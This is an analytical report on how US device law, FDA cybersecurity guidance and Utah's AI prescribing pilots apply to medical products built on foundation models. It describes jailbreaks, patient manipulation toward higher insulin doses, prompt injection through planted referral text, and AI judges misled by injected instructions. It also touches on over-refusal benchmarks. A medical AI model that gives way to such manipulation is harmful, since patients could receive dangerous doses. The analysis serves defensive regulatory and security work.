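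Independent review is the hardest condition to apply to a foundation model. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends describing the software's intended use, patient population and required inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A vendor could supply all of this for a records assistant and still leave a clinician unable to tell why the model left an allergy out of a particular summary. The clinician would have to check the chart, which is the work the hospital bought the tool to avoid.

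None of the four conditions concerns resistance to manipulation, so a product can fall outside device law, including its cybersecurity duties, without anyone having tested the product's safeguards.

### What makes a device a cyber device

Section 524B(c) defines a cyber device in three parts, all of which must apply.

The device must include software that the sponsor, meaning the company applying to the FDA, has validated, installed or authorised. The FDA counts firmware and programmable logic as software. A device that uses a hosted model meets this requirement even if the model's supplier replaces it with a version the sponsor has never seen or authorised, because the manufacturer's own app is also software.

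The device must also have the "ability to connect to the internet". The FDA includes any device that can connect by any means, even unintentionally, reasoning that someone may connect it regardless of the sponsor's plans. The agency's examples include cloud services, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, serial ports and the magnetic links that doctors use to program implants. A USB port is enough even if technicians plug into it only briefly for servicing. A model running on a hospital server with no internet access would therefore still meet this part of the definition if the server has a network port.

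Finally, the device must have technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The dosing device meets this requirement because its patient accounts, cloud server and link to a glucose meter are all open to ordinary hacking. Lawyers could dispute whether a jailbreak is also such a threat, but the device meets the requirement either way. The FDA's wording could also cover safeguard failures. The agency prefers "threat surface" to "attack surface" because a threat can endanger a device without being an attack, as when a confused patient gets past a safeguard by accident.

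Nearly any medical device built on a foundation model will meet this definition. A separate question is whether the resulting duties cover the model's refusals as well as its servers and passwords.

### Who has to file with the FDA

Section 524B imposes duties on anyone who submits one of five kinds of application. The most familiar are the 510(k), the De Novo request for novel devices of low or moderate risk, and the premarket approval application for the highest-risk devices. The other two, the product development protocol and the humanitarian device exemption, are much rarer.

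Many low-risk devices are exempt from 510(k) review. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance applies to them too, but only as advice. The statutory list also excludes applications to study an unapproved device in patients, although the guidance makes separate recommendations for them.

The FDA is also running a digital health pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). MedTech Dive reports that participants can collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation requirements. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Section 524B, as worded, places no duties on a company that files none of the five applications, although the FDA could impose similar duties as a condition of the pilot. This gap is significant because a therapy agent may talk to people in serious distress.

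Devices not covered by section 524B may still be subject to general device law. In its clearance letter to UpDoc, FDA (2025) listed a manufacturer's main obligations, including registration, truthful labelling, quality management and reporting of adverse events. These rules may well require a manufacturer to investigate and correct a safeguard failure. But they do not specifically require a software bill of materials or a plan for handling vulnerabilities, both of which section 524B requires.

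A company that fails to make a required filing is breaking the law. The letter warns UpDoc that failing to file for a significant change to its device would make the device adulterated and misbranded, two of the main violations in federal device law. But until the FDA acts against such a company, nobody at the agency will have seen its security plan.

### One model, three sets of duties

Suppose a supplier updates its hosted model, and the new version gives insulin doses where the old one would have referred the question to a clinician. The dosing device, the records assistant and a low-risk device exempt from 510(k) review all use the model.

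The model has the same weakness in all three products, but the companies' legal duties differ. The manufacturer of the dosing device has all the duties under section 524B. The manufacturer of the exempt device has only the general duties, plus the FDA's advice on cybersecurity. The vendor of the records assistant has no duties under device law as long as its tool remains administrative software.

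Small changes could bring the records assistant under device law. If it began to recommend treatments, it would have to meet all four conditions for decision support. A tool that advised a stroke team during an emergency would probably fail the independent-review condition. Interpreting an attached X-ray would certainly count as analyzing a medical image, though reading the text of a scanned letter probably would not. The tool would also lose the exclusion for any function that the vendor let patients use to decide about their own treatment.

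The hospital-run model is the least certain case. Staff ask it about drugs and treatment protocols, so it is more than administrative software. It may qualify as decision support if it shows its sources and staff have time to check them. Otherwise it may be a device with no regulatory filing.

| Product | Medical device? | Cyber device? | Premarket filing? | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
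| Dosing device | Yes | Yes | Yes, 510(k) | Section 524B and general device law |
| Exempt low-risk device | Yes | Almost certainly | No | General device law |
| Records assistant | No, if administrative only | Not applicable | No | No device law |
| Hospital-run model | Depends on its use | Yes, if it is a device | None so far | Unclear |

### When a hospital becomes a manufacturer

A hospital can alter a finished device or build something new from a general-purpose model, and the law is clearer about the first.

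A manufacturer generally needs a new 510(k) if it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, as FDA reminded UpDoc. For some changes, it can instead rely on a plan that FDA authorised in advance. Under FDA's quality rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer and has a manufacturer's responsibilities. A hospital could well be a remanufacturer if it fine-tuned the model inside the dosing device or removed the device's dose cap.

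Changing a setting that the manufacturer provides is different, because the setting is part of the device that the FDA reviewed. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA suggests that labelling identify user changes that could increase security risk. If a filter has an off switch, the manufacturer should therefore warn hospitals about using it. A hospital that turns the filter off has weakened a safeguard but probably has not become a manufacturer.

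The hospital-run model got its medical purpose from the hospital, which fine-tuned it on patient records and offered it to clinicians. If that purpose makes it a medical device, the hospital is the obvious candidate for its manufacturer, since the original developer never intended a medical use. The hospital did not remanufacture a device, because the model was not a medical device before the hospital adapted it.

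The hospital could reasonably argue that it does not have to file a 510(k), because a 510(k) is a notice of intent to market a device and a hospital that uses a model only on its own wards does not sell it. FDA rules also exempt licensed practitioners from registration when they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice, though this exemption probably does not cover a hospital system with thousands of staff. The hospital's argument would be much weaker if it supplied the model to other hospitals, and it should get legal advice before doing so.

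### Generative AI devices the FDA has cleared

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, cleared on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The FDA formally classifies it under a regulation on calculators for predicting lung function, which also covers the earlier d-Nav system.

The summary FDA published with the letter describes "voice and chat interfaces" as a key difference from d-Nav but does not name the technology behind them. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The Weekly Inference* that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm determines the dose.

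This design largely explains the conflicting reports. The FDA has cleared one device whose maker says it uses a patient-facing language model, but the agency does not count it as a generative AI device. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that an FDA spokesperson also said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. But if UpDoc's description is accurate, MedTech Dive went too far in reporting that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

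The FDA can defend its count, because patients can enter their readings manually and the dose never comes from the language model. But the conversation matters to safety. UpDoc limits each insulin adjustment to 20% unless the clinician sets another limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The lock cannot help if the symptom goes unrecorded because the conversation was confused or manipulated. The company did software, cybersecurity and usability testing but no clinical testing.

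Several other generative AI products are at earlier stages. The FDA has given breakthrough designation to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and to a Modella AI tool that analyses pathology images and clinical data. The designation offers extra help and faster review but is not permission to sell. All of these tools analyse medical images, so their makers cannot use the decision-support exclusion for that work.

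### The legal status of Utah's pilots

Utah's AI pilots operate under state agreements that do not settle whether the tools are medical devices. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. Utah waived its rules on unprofessional conduct for Doctronic, according to The Next Web (2026). The office states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that these agreements apply only to state law and do not interfere with the FDA's authority over devices.

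Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Utah's arrangements give the executives' position some support, because each prescription goes out under a human physician's licence. But physicians routinely use devices in their work, so a physician's name on a prescription does not settle whether the software that produced it is a device.

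In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI system start treatment by prescribing for acne under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It was one of three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans or medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

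Nolla's system may prescribe only topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. These limits should make a successful jailbreak much less dangerous if software outside the model enforces them. Some still depend on truthful answers, since a patient could deny being pregnant.

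Physician review is supposed to loosen in three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes them as follows:

1. Two independent Utah physicians approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy.
2. Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the system has issued them. To reach this stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a rule that should have stopped it.
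3. Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month and immediately review any adverse event or clinical disagreement.

In the final stage, as many as nine in ten prescriptions could therefore go out without a physician ever seeing them.

The case for treating the system as a device becomes stronger as review loosens. At first, Nolla could argue that its system makes recommendations that physicians can review independently. By the final stage, it would be diagnosing acne and prescribing treatment with no professional involved in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with the decision-support exclusion. Doctronic's pilot follows a similar path. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was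 still reviewing every refill. That reason will no longer apply once the pilot moves past this stage.

The state agreements also include some security duties. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, requires the company to obtain any federal permits it needs. Its cybersecurity clause mainly covers preventing data leaks, but Nolla must also verify the integrity of its software and update its security framework as new threats emerge. The clause does not mention a list of components or a way for outside researchers to report flaws, both of which section 524B requires.

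The state's supervision is strict in some respects. Companies must report a critical system failure or severe adverse event within 24 hours, which triggers a return to full physician review. The office also says independent auditors stress-test the guardrails, but it does not say whether they try to jailbreak the model.

### Federal oversight or state sandboxes

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for national oversight in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). Bressman contends that software that prescribes refills on its own meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. A bill in Congress would allow AI systems to prescribe with state approval, and Bressman takes this as a sign that the law is at best unsettled. Without national standards, companies can propose their own benchmarks, persuade a state to accept them and study the results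 later.

But Bressman does not think ordinary device review is enough. That review suits software with a narrow task, whereas a generative model can interpret test results, adjust doses and counsel patients. Bressman would prefer a licensing system closer to the one for physicians, with competency tests and continuing supervision. The FDA is considering a similar idea, competency-based assessment, in its August discussion paper. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) writes that provider groups want the agency to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools they make.

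Supporters of state sandboxes reply that old rules can block useful products for reasons unrelated to safety. Utah's AI office argues that a small, supervised pilot is a good way to find out whether a rule needs changing. Patients may also get cheaper, easier care. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) argues that the FDA is right to hold back because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told reporters that Doctronic had so far been too cautious, often referring uncontroversial cases to doctors.

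Utah's approach is a reasonable way to test whether an AI system should be allowed to prescribe, but it is much less suited to dealing with a weakness in the model. Utah can end an agreement at any time, but its contract with one company does not require the model's supplier to fix a flaw or warn other customers. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and a bypass found in Utah may work just as well on products there.

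The FDA could regulate the security of these products without shutting down the pilots, because Utah's agreements leave federal law in force. It could decide which of the systems are devices and require their makers to file, while Utah continued to decide who may prescribe. An essay on LexBlog argues for a similar division, in which federal standards cover medical products without duplicating state regulation of medical practice.

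## Assessing a safeguard failure as a security risk

Suppose a patient uses persuasive messages to get the dosing device to recommend more insulin than her clinician allows, and the manufacturer finds out. Section 524B covers the device, but the manufacturer must still decide whether to treat the failure as a security vulnerability, a performance defect or misuse. That classification affects who investigates, how they estimate the risk and whether they decide anything needs fixing.

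### Vulnerability, defect or misuse

A product has a performance defect if it fails in ordinary use to do what its manufacturer designed it to do. If the insulin assistant sometimes names a forbidden dose in reply to a normal question, quality engineers will want to know how often this happens and how badly it could hurt someone. Misuse is using the product in a way the manufacturer did not intend, such as asking the insulin assistant about a relative's heart medication. If the failure is a vulnerability, security engineers will want to know what someone could deliberately make the product do.

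The same failure can be both a defect and a vulnerability. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance gives the example of a clinician who encounters an unknown software anomaly during normal use. Engineers might accept the risk because the anomaly appears only sporadically. But an attacker could look for the same anomaly and find a way to trigger it continuously, which might make the risk unacceptable. Safeguards in foundation models often fail in this way. An assistant that names a forbidden dose once in several thousand conversations has a defect, and it also has a vulnerability if someone can trigger the failure on demand.

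Calling the failure misuse does not excuse the manufacturer either. The FDA considers reasonably foreseeable misuse when it assesses a device's security, and it wants manufacturers to treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities and weak security controls as foreseeable. People have been jailbreaking chatbots in public for years, so the maker of a medical chatbot can hardly claim that jailbreaking was unforeseeable.

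It makes sense to record a failure under every label that fits. Which label is most useful depends largely on who caused the failure.

### Who causes the failure

A patient who persuades her insulin assistant to name a higher dose is an authorised user and also the person most likely to be hurt. A clinician who does the same puts someone else at risk, for example when a nurse persuades the hospital-run model to drop a warning about an opioid dose. The security label partly fits both cases, even if neither user means any harm. But staff who think of the patient as an attacker may respond badly, for example by locking her account when she needs advice. It is better to start by treating these cases as misuse, because this leads designers to ask why patients push for higher doses. The security assessment can then establish how easily they succeed.

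The security label fits much better when a third party plants text for the model to read, because someone with no authority over the patient's care has then changed the output of the patient's device or her doctor's software. Device security researchers already study a similar attack called false data injection. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can feed malicious data to a machine-learning model through a connected product such as a glucose meter. The attacker doesn't need to break into the device that contains the model. The same team had earlier judged 11 of 15 devices susceptible. A tampered referral letter could mislead the records assistant in much the same way as a tampered meter misleads a dosing algorithm.

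How to classify a safeguard failure on the operator's side depends on authority and intent. An intruder who alters the hospital-run model has tampered with it, which is a security matter. An administrator who switches off a filter is entitled to change the settings. Doing so is misuse if the manufacturer warned against it, but if there was no warning, the product arguably has a design defect. When fine-tuning or a supplier's update weakens the model's refusals, the defect is in how the organisation controls changes. Any of these changes can leave a weakness for someone else to exploit, so the manufacturer or hospital should redo its security assessment even if there has been no security incident.

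| Who causes the failure | Example | Most useful label | Does the security label fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or clinician | Talks the model into naming a forbidden dose | Misuse | Partly |
| Third party | Plants an instruction in a referral letter | Vulnerability | Yes |
| Operator, on purpose | Switches off a filter | Misuse or design defect | Only if others can exploit the gap |
| Operator or supplier, by accident | Erodes refusals through fine-tuning or an update | Performance defect | Only if others can exploit the gap |

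### Threat modelling and the two risk assessments

The FDA's method starts with a threat model, in which the manufacturer works out what it has to protect, what could threaten it, where the weaknesses are and how to counter the threats. The FDA recommends doing this throughout the design process and for the whole system around the device, including hospital networks and update servers. It also recommends that the manufacturer state its assumptions. For example, it suggests assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay data on it.

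The dosing device's system includes the phone app, the patient's account, the glucose meter, the cloud server, the dose calculator and the supplier's hosted model. An ordinary threat model would cover stolen passwords and intercepted glucose readings. Because this system includes a foundation model, the manufacturer also needs to list every source of text the model reads, every action it can trigger and everyone who can change the model. The manufacturer can reasonably assume, by analogy with the FDA's assumption about networks, that an adversary can write some of the text the model reads. The threat model should also cover the supplier's updates, even though the supplier is a business partner.

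The FDA also asks for several "views", which are diagrams of the system with explanations. One view covers attacks that could harm many patients at once. The agency's example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together when there are too few staff to watch every patient. The dosing device could fail on this scale if an update weakened the model's refusals for every patient at once, or if one patient posted a working jailbreak online and others copied it.

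The manufacturer then carries out two separate risk assessments. The safety assessment follows ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The security assessment examines how a threat could exploit a vulnerability to cause harm. Each team has to check the other's controls, because a control that reduces one risk may create another. For example, a filter that blocks all talk of large insulin doses would make the assistant harder to jailbreak, but it might also stop the assistant from helping a patient who has just injected too much by mistake.

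If the design only partly fixes a known vulnerability, the FDA wants the manufacturer to assess that vulnerability as a reasonably foreseeable risk. Refusal training is always a partial fix. The manufacturer can add further controls or transfer some of the risk to the user, if the user knows about the risk and can manage it. Telling patients in the manual not to trick the assistant would not meet that standard.

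### Exploitability in place of probability

Safety engineers can often estimate the probability of a failure from past failures. If a pump's battery has failed about once in 10,000 hours, the next batch of the same battery will probably fail at about the same rate. According to the FDA, however, nobody can estimate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling. An attacker chooses when to act, and a weakness that nobody has ever used may be widely exploited a day after someone publishes instructions. Security assessors instead look at exploitability, meaning how readily a threat could use the vulnerability.

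The exploitability of a bypass depends on the access, skill and number of attempts it requires, and on whether a method that works for one person will work for others. Jailbreaks are easy to exploit by nearly all of these measures. The patient already has an account, needs no programming skill and can usually try as often as she likes. Prompt injection may be harder because the attacker must first get text into the model's input, although a compromised browser extension like the one Lee and colleagues simulated would be enough. Someone would need access to the hospital-run model's files to remove its refusals.

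Before selling a device, a manufacturer can either assume worst-case exploitability and add controls to match, or justify a lower rating that will hold for the product's whole life. The FDA expects exploitability to rise over that life because, if a penetration tester could exploit a weakness, attackers will probably become better able to do so.

A milder rating for refusal training would be hard to defend, because the few models that have held up under attack did so in tests involving weapons and hacking, and there is no comparable result for insulin doses. A manufacturer would do better to assume that somebody will eventually get past the model's refusals and focus on what could happen next.

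### Security testing before sale

The FDA recommends several kinds of security test. In abuse and misuse cases, testers deliberately use the product wrongly. In fuzz testing, software sends it many malformed or unexpected inputs. Testers also look for chains of minor weaknesses that together create a serious one.

Penetration testers go further and try to exploit any weaknesses they find. The FDA wants their reports to cover the testers' expertise and independence from the developers, as well as the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. If an outside firm did the work, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report.

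Most of this applies to safeguards. The duration of a test is especially informative, since AISI's testers have needed minutes to break some models and hours to break others. Finding no jailbreaks in an afternoon is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold. The testers should be independent of the model supplier as well as the manufacturer, because the supplier trained the model's refusals. At least one tester should also have relevant clinical expertise, because a security specialist might miss a dangerous dose recommendation that a diabetes nurse would notice at once.

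The FDA suggests repeating security tests at intervals that match the risk, for example every year. Annual testing is too infrequent for a hosted model that the supplier could change in any week. The manufacturer should at least rerun its attack tests whenever it learns of a new version, and regularly run a smaller set to check for changes the supplier has not announced.

Engineers may leave a defect alone in ordinary software testing because its effect is small or unlikely. They may need to fix the same defect in security testing because someone could exploit it to cause greater or different harm.

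The public record suggests that many manufacturers have not assessed security risks thoroughly, or at least have not described doing so. Mitra and colleagues examined the published summaries of machine-learning devices that the FDA had authorised, using data up to April 2025. For over 65% of the devices, the manufacturer either gave no information about how it assessed security or used a method the researchers considered inadequate. No summary from before 2014 mentioned a security risk assessment, though more recent summaries mention security more often. Published summaries leave out much of what FDA reviewers see, so the true share of devices with inadequate assessments may be lower.

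### Controlled and uncontrolled risk in the dosing device

In its 2016 guidance on devices already in use, the FDA explains how to decide whether a vulnerability needs urgent action. The manufacturer weighs how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability against how severely a patient could be hurt as a result. The risk is controlled if the danger that remains after existing protections is acceptably low, and uncontrolled otherwise. An easily exploited vulnerability may therefore present a controlled risk if the worst result is a minor inconvenience, as may a potentially fatal one that is extremely difficult to exploit.

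For example, a patient might take 20 units of long-acting insulin a day, with a maximum of 30 set by her clinician. In the first version of the dosing device, there is no separate dose calculator, and the foundation model works out the dose and gives it to her. She gets it to recommend 60 units just by typing messages, so exploitability is high. Three times her usual dose could cause a severe and possibly fatal drop in blood sugar. This risk is uncontrolled, and further refusal training would probably not change that, because the manufacturer could not show that the new refusals would hold.

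The actual device has a calculator outside the model. Suppose the calculator limits each change in dose to 20%, the default in UpDoc's system, and the app shows the patient only the calculator's dose. The model may still agree in conversation that she needs 60 units, but the app will display 20. The calculator is a compensating control because it reduces the harm a jailbreak can do, even though it doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak.

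However, the calculator cannot protect her from false information. If a falsely high glucose reading enters through the conversation, the calculator might raise the dose from 20 units to 24. A second false reading would raise it to 28.8, and a third to the clinician's maximum of 30, which is 50% more than her starting dose. An attacker who could corrupt her readings for long enough would therefore reach the maximum without breaking the calculator. The risk is controlled only if 30 units would be safe for her on a day when she needed only 20.

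The manufacturer could close much of this gap by taking readings directly from the meter. It could also use fixed, pre-approved text for every message about doses, so that a manipulated model could not show her advice to ignore the figure on the screen.

| Version of the device | Exploitability of the model's refusals | Worst plausible overdose | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sets the dose | High | 60 units or more | Uncontrolled |
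| The calculator sets the dose, using readings from the conversation | High | 30 units, after repeated false readings | Depends on the patient's maximum |
| The calculator sets the dose, using readings from the meter, and all dose messages are fixed text | High | None through the conversation alone | Probably controlled |

These ratings cover only overdoses. If a manipulated conversation made the assistant miss symptoms of low blood sugar, none of these checks would help, so the manufacturer has to rate that harm separately.

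In this example, penetration testers could start with an already jailbroken model and try to get a dangerous dose past the calculator and onto the screen. The manufacturer would learn much more about patient safety from that test than from another count of how often the model refuses.

### Why average pass rates mislead

A manufacturer might report that its assistant refused 99% of the forbidden requests in a test. This figure describes single requests, but someone who wants the forbidden answer will keep trying after a refusal.

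If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1% chance per attempt, the attacker has about an even chance of success after 69 attempts and an 87% chance after 200.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 87% | More than 99.9% |
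| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

To limit an attacker with 200 attempts to a 1% chance of success, the manufacturer would need a safeguard that fails in no more than about 1 in 20,000 attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 test attempts without a failure, and the manufacturer would have to repeat the testing whenever the supplier changed the model.

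Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can understate or overstate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker learns from each refusal, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. But some requests may never succeed, however many times the attacker tries.

An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Two assistants could each pass 99% of their tests but fail in different ways. The first fails on any wording about once in a hundred tries. The second always fails on one wording in a hundred and never on the rest. If testers try 1,000 wordings once each, they will see about ten failures from either assistant. But a person who finds a wording that always works on the second assistant can keep using it and post it for others, who will succeed on their first attempt. Testers can distinguish the two assistants by repeating each wording that failed,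 say 20 times. The first assistant will usually refuse all 20, and the second will refuse none.

The manufacturer can also limit the number of attempts. A limit of ten would cut the chance of success from 87% to about 10% in the example above. But an automatic lockout could prevent a patient with diabetes from getting advice in an emergency, so after several refusals the device might instead alert her clinician. Limits don't protect a product built on an open-weight model if the attacker can download the same model and practise on it in private.

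An average pass rate is still useful in the safety assessment because it gives a fair estimate of how often the assistant will fail patients who are not trying to make it fail. This holds only if the test questions resemble the ones those patients ask.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In the August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers testing resistance to manipulation as one of a device's competencies, much as an examining board might test a doctor. The paper does not change what manufacturers have to do, and the FDA says it does not even propose expectations for the evidence in future applications. The comment period closed on 19 October with more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

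Traditional evaluation relies on testing a representative sample. The FDA's starting point is that the range of possible inputs and outputs for generative AI may be "too large for such testing to be practical" (paper quoted in RAPS, 2026).

The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid with two axes, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed summary by a consultancy that prepares FDA applications. One axis is how independently the function acts, which ranges from giving general information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A function higher on either axis would need more evidence.

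Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. The dosing device would therefore face demanding requirements, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its rank. The FDA may also rate patient-facing functions as more serious because patients cannot check the answers, and it would consider how a conversation might move from giving general information to telling the patient what to do.

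Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the grid resembles ISO 14971, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. When a function acts more independently, fewer people can catch a wrong output, so the output is more likely to hurt someone. The grid is therefore a tool for assessing safety, and it doesn't account for how easily someone could cause a wrong output deliberately. A poison ivy chatbot that reads web pages could be low on the grid and still be very easy to manipulate. The FDA recognises in its cybersecurity guidance that a device with a small software risk may have a significant cybersecurity risk, and vice versa.

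Others have criticised the grid for being vague. Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how much testing each region of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports having two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It worries that sharp lines between categories would encourage manufacturers to design around the lines instead of the risks.

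### Adversarial prompting as a competency

The FDA would test a device's competencies partly through benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. The paper lists ten elements a benchmark might cover. According to Innolitics, element S.2, on keeping to the device's scope, covers adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off topic. A device also fails if it refuses too much. The tests would apply to the finished device as users encounter it, so a manufacturer could get credit for its filters and outer checks.

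Penalising excessive refusal improves on security testing alone, because a penetration tester has no reason to object to an assistant that refuses everything. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, a benchmark from January 2026, contains 31,920 harmless health questions that are close to the limit of what a model should answer, in seven categories that include self-harm and medical misinformation. The study tested 30 models and counted their needless refusals. It also scored how well they gave safe, general guidance, instead of refusing or complying fully, when a full answer could be dangerous. For example, a patient who asks how much insulin is too much may be afraid that she has already taken it. A good assistant would describe the signs of low blood sugar and tell her how to get help, without naming a lethal amount.

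Element S.2 also suits failures caused by patients. Frightened or lonely people may plead emotionally or let a conversation wander, and it makes little sense to call this an attack. A competency test can include these behaviors without anyone having to decide whether the patient is an adversary.

Benchmarking is less suitable for assessing the risk from determined attackers. A benchmark normally produces an average score, which has the problems described above. A device that withstood 99 out of 100 test attacks would score well, but a security assessor would want to examine the one that succeeded. Innolitics also reports that the FDA is interested in benchmarks that many manufacturers could share, and that the agency recognises the risk of public test questions leaking into a model's training data. This risk is particularly great with attacks, because a supplier could train its model to refuse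 the published ones.

The paper also allows AI models to act as judges, provided they are as independent as human experts would have to be. An AI judge that reads the transcript of a prompt injection attack also reads the planted instruction, and might follow it. Manufacturers should also test the judge against attacks and have clinicians check a sample of its verdicts.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the idea of competency and would prefer to test defined tasks under the manufacturer's intended conditions of use. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, since a high score on general medical knowledge is little evidence of how well a device performs a particular task. It would be a poor way to test safeguards, because an attacker will not keep to the intended tasks.

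The FDA had already treated AI threats as a cybersecurity matter in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. According to Mitra and colleagues, the draft lists data poisoning, theft of the model, leaks of its data and evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs to make the model err. It also lists overfitting, bias and declining performance when an adversary causes them. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are closest to evasion. The FDA issued the draft for comment, so it is not yet settled advice. Covington's August 2026 account of how the agency's AI policy developed does not mention a final version, so manufacturers should check the draft's status before relying on it.

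The two documents are compatible. A manufacturer could use a benchmark like S.2 to show that its device copes with ordinary patients, including difficult ones, and a penetration test to find out what a determined person could do. Submitting a good benchmark score in place of the penetration test would be a mistake.

### A threat model of a healthcare chatbot

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) gives an example of a threat model for a clinical product built on a language model. It models a representative system with a web application for users, a store of patient records, the language model, outside services such as translation, and an orchestrator, which is software that plans tasks and passes information between the other parts.

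They divided the system into eight zones of trust, including the user, the patient records, the outside services and the management of the model. They treated any data flow between zones as a possible route of attack and assumed that flows within a zone were secure. They then drew an attack tree for interfering with medical care, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that could lead to it in the branches below. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all succeed. For example, to corrupt the model through its training data, an attacker needs access to the data, a model that is still being retrained and weak screening of that data. The hospital-run model could easily meet the last two conditions.

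The researchers scored four risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the scores.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi call the first score likelihood, but they based it on the clinical knowledge and technical skill an attack requires, which is closer to exploitability. They scored each risk by its easiest attack route instead of averaging all the routes. For both misdiagnosis and medication advice, that route was prompt injection, which requires little skill and no medical training. They use the term for attacks by users as well as third parties. Tampering with the model scored only 2 or 3 for likelihood because it requires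 much more access.

The scores are the researchers' own judgements and have yet to be validated with clinicians and security specialists. The multiplication also gives a false impression of precision, since nothing establishes that a risk of 20 is a quarter worse than one of 16. The researchers left defences for later work, so the study does not show how far an independent dose check would reduce the score for medication advice. The map of zones and routes is more useful than the numbers, and manufacturers could adapt it to their own products.

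### Whether obeying text crosses a boundary

The map also helps to answer a serious objection to treating safeguard failures as security problems. Someone who hacks an infusion pump crosses a clear boundary by gaining access or control they were not supposed to have. But a language model is built to respond to text, so a patient who types a message and gets the model to do what it asks has used the product's normal interface, and the product has done the kind of thing it was built to do. The model has no internal boundary between instructions and information for an attacker to cross. And if every foundation model can be persuaded to bypass its safeguards, calling this a vulnerability will permanently label every product as vulnerable, which does not help anyone decide what to fix.

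The objection is right about the inside of the model, but a security assessment covers the whole system. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's map, a translation service is in a different zone from the patient's records and the model. If text from that service changes a medication recommendation, an outsider has crossed a trust boundary and influenced a decision that belongs to the clinician. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify such boundaries from the connections between a device and everything outside it. The FDA's definition of a vulnerability requires only a weakness that a threat could exploit.

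Security engineers have also dealt with a similar problem in SQL injection, where someone types text into a web form and a database runs it as a command. Here too, the attacker uses the normal interface, and nobody doubts that the website has a vulnerability. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and user text to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable method for foundation models, so prompt injection is harder to fix, but it is still a vulnerability.

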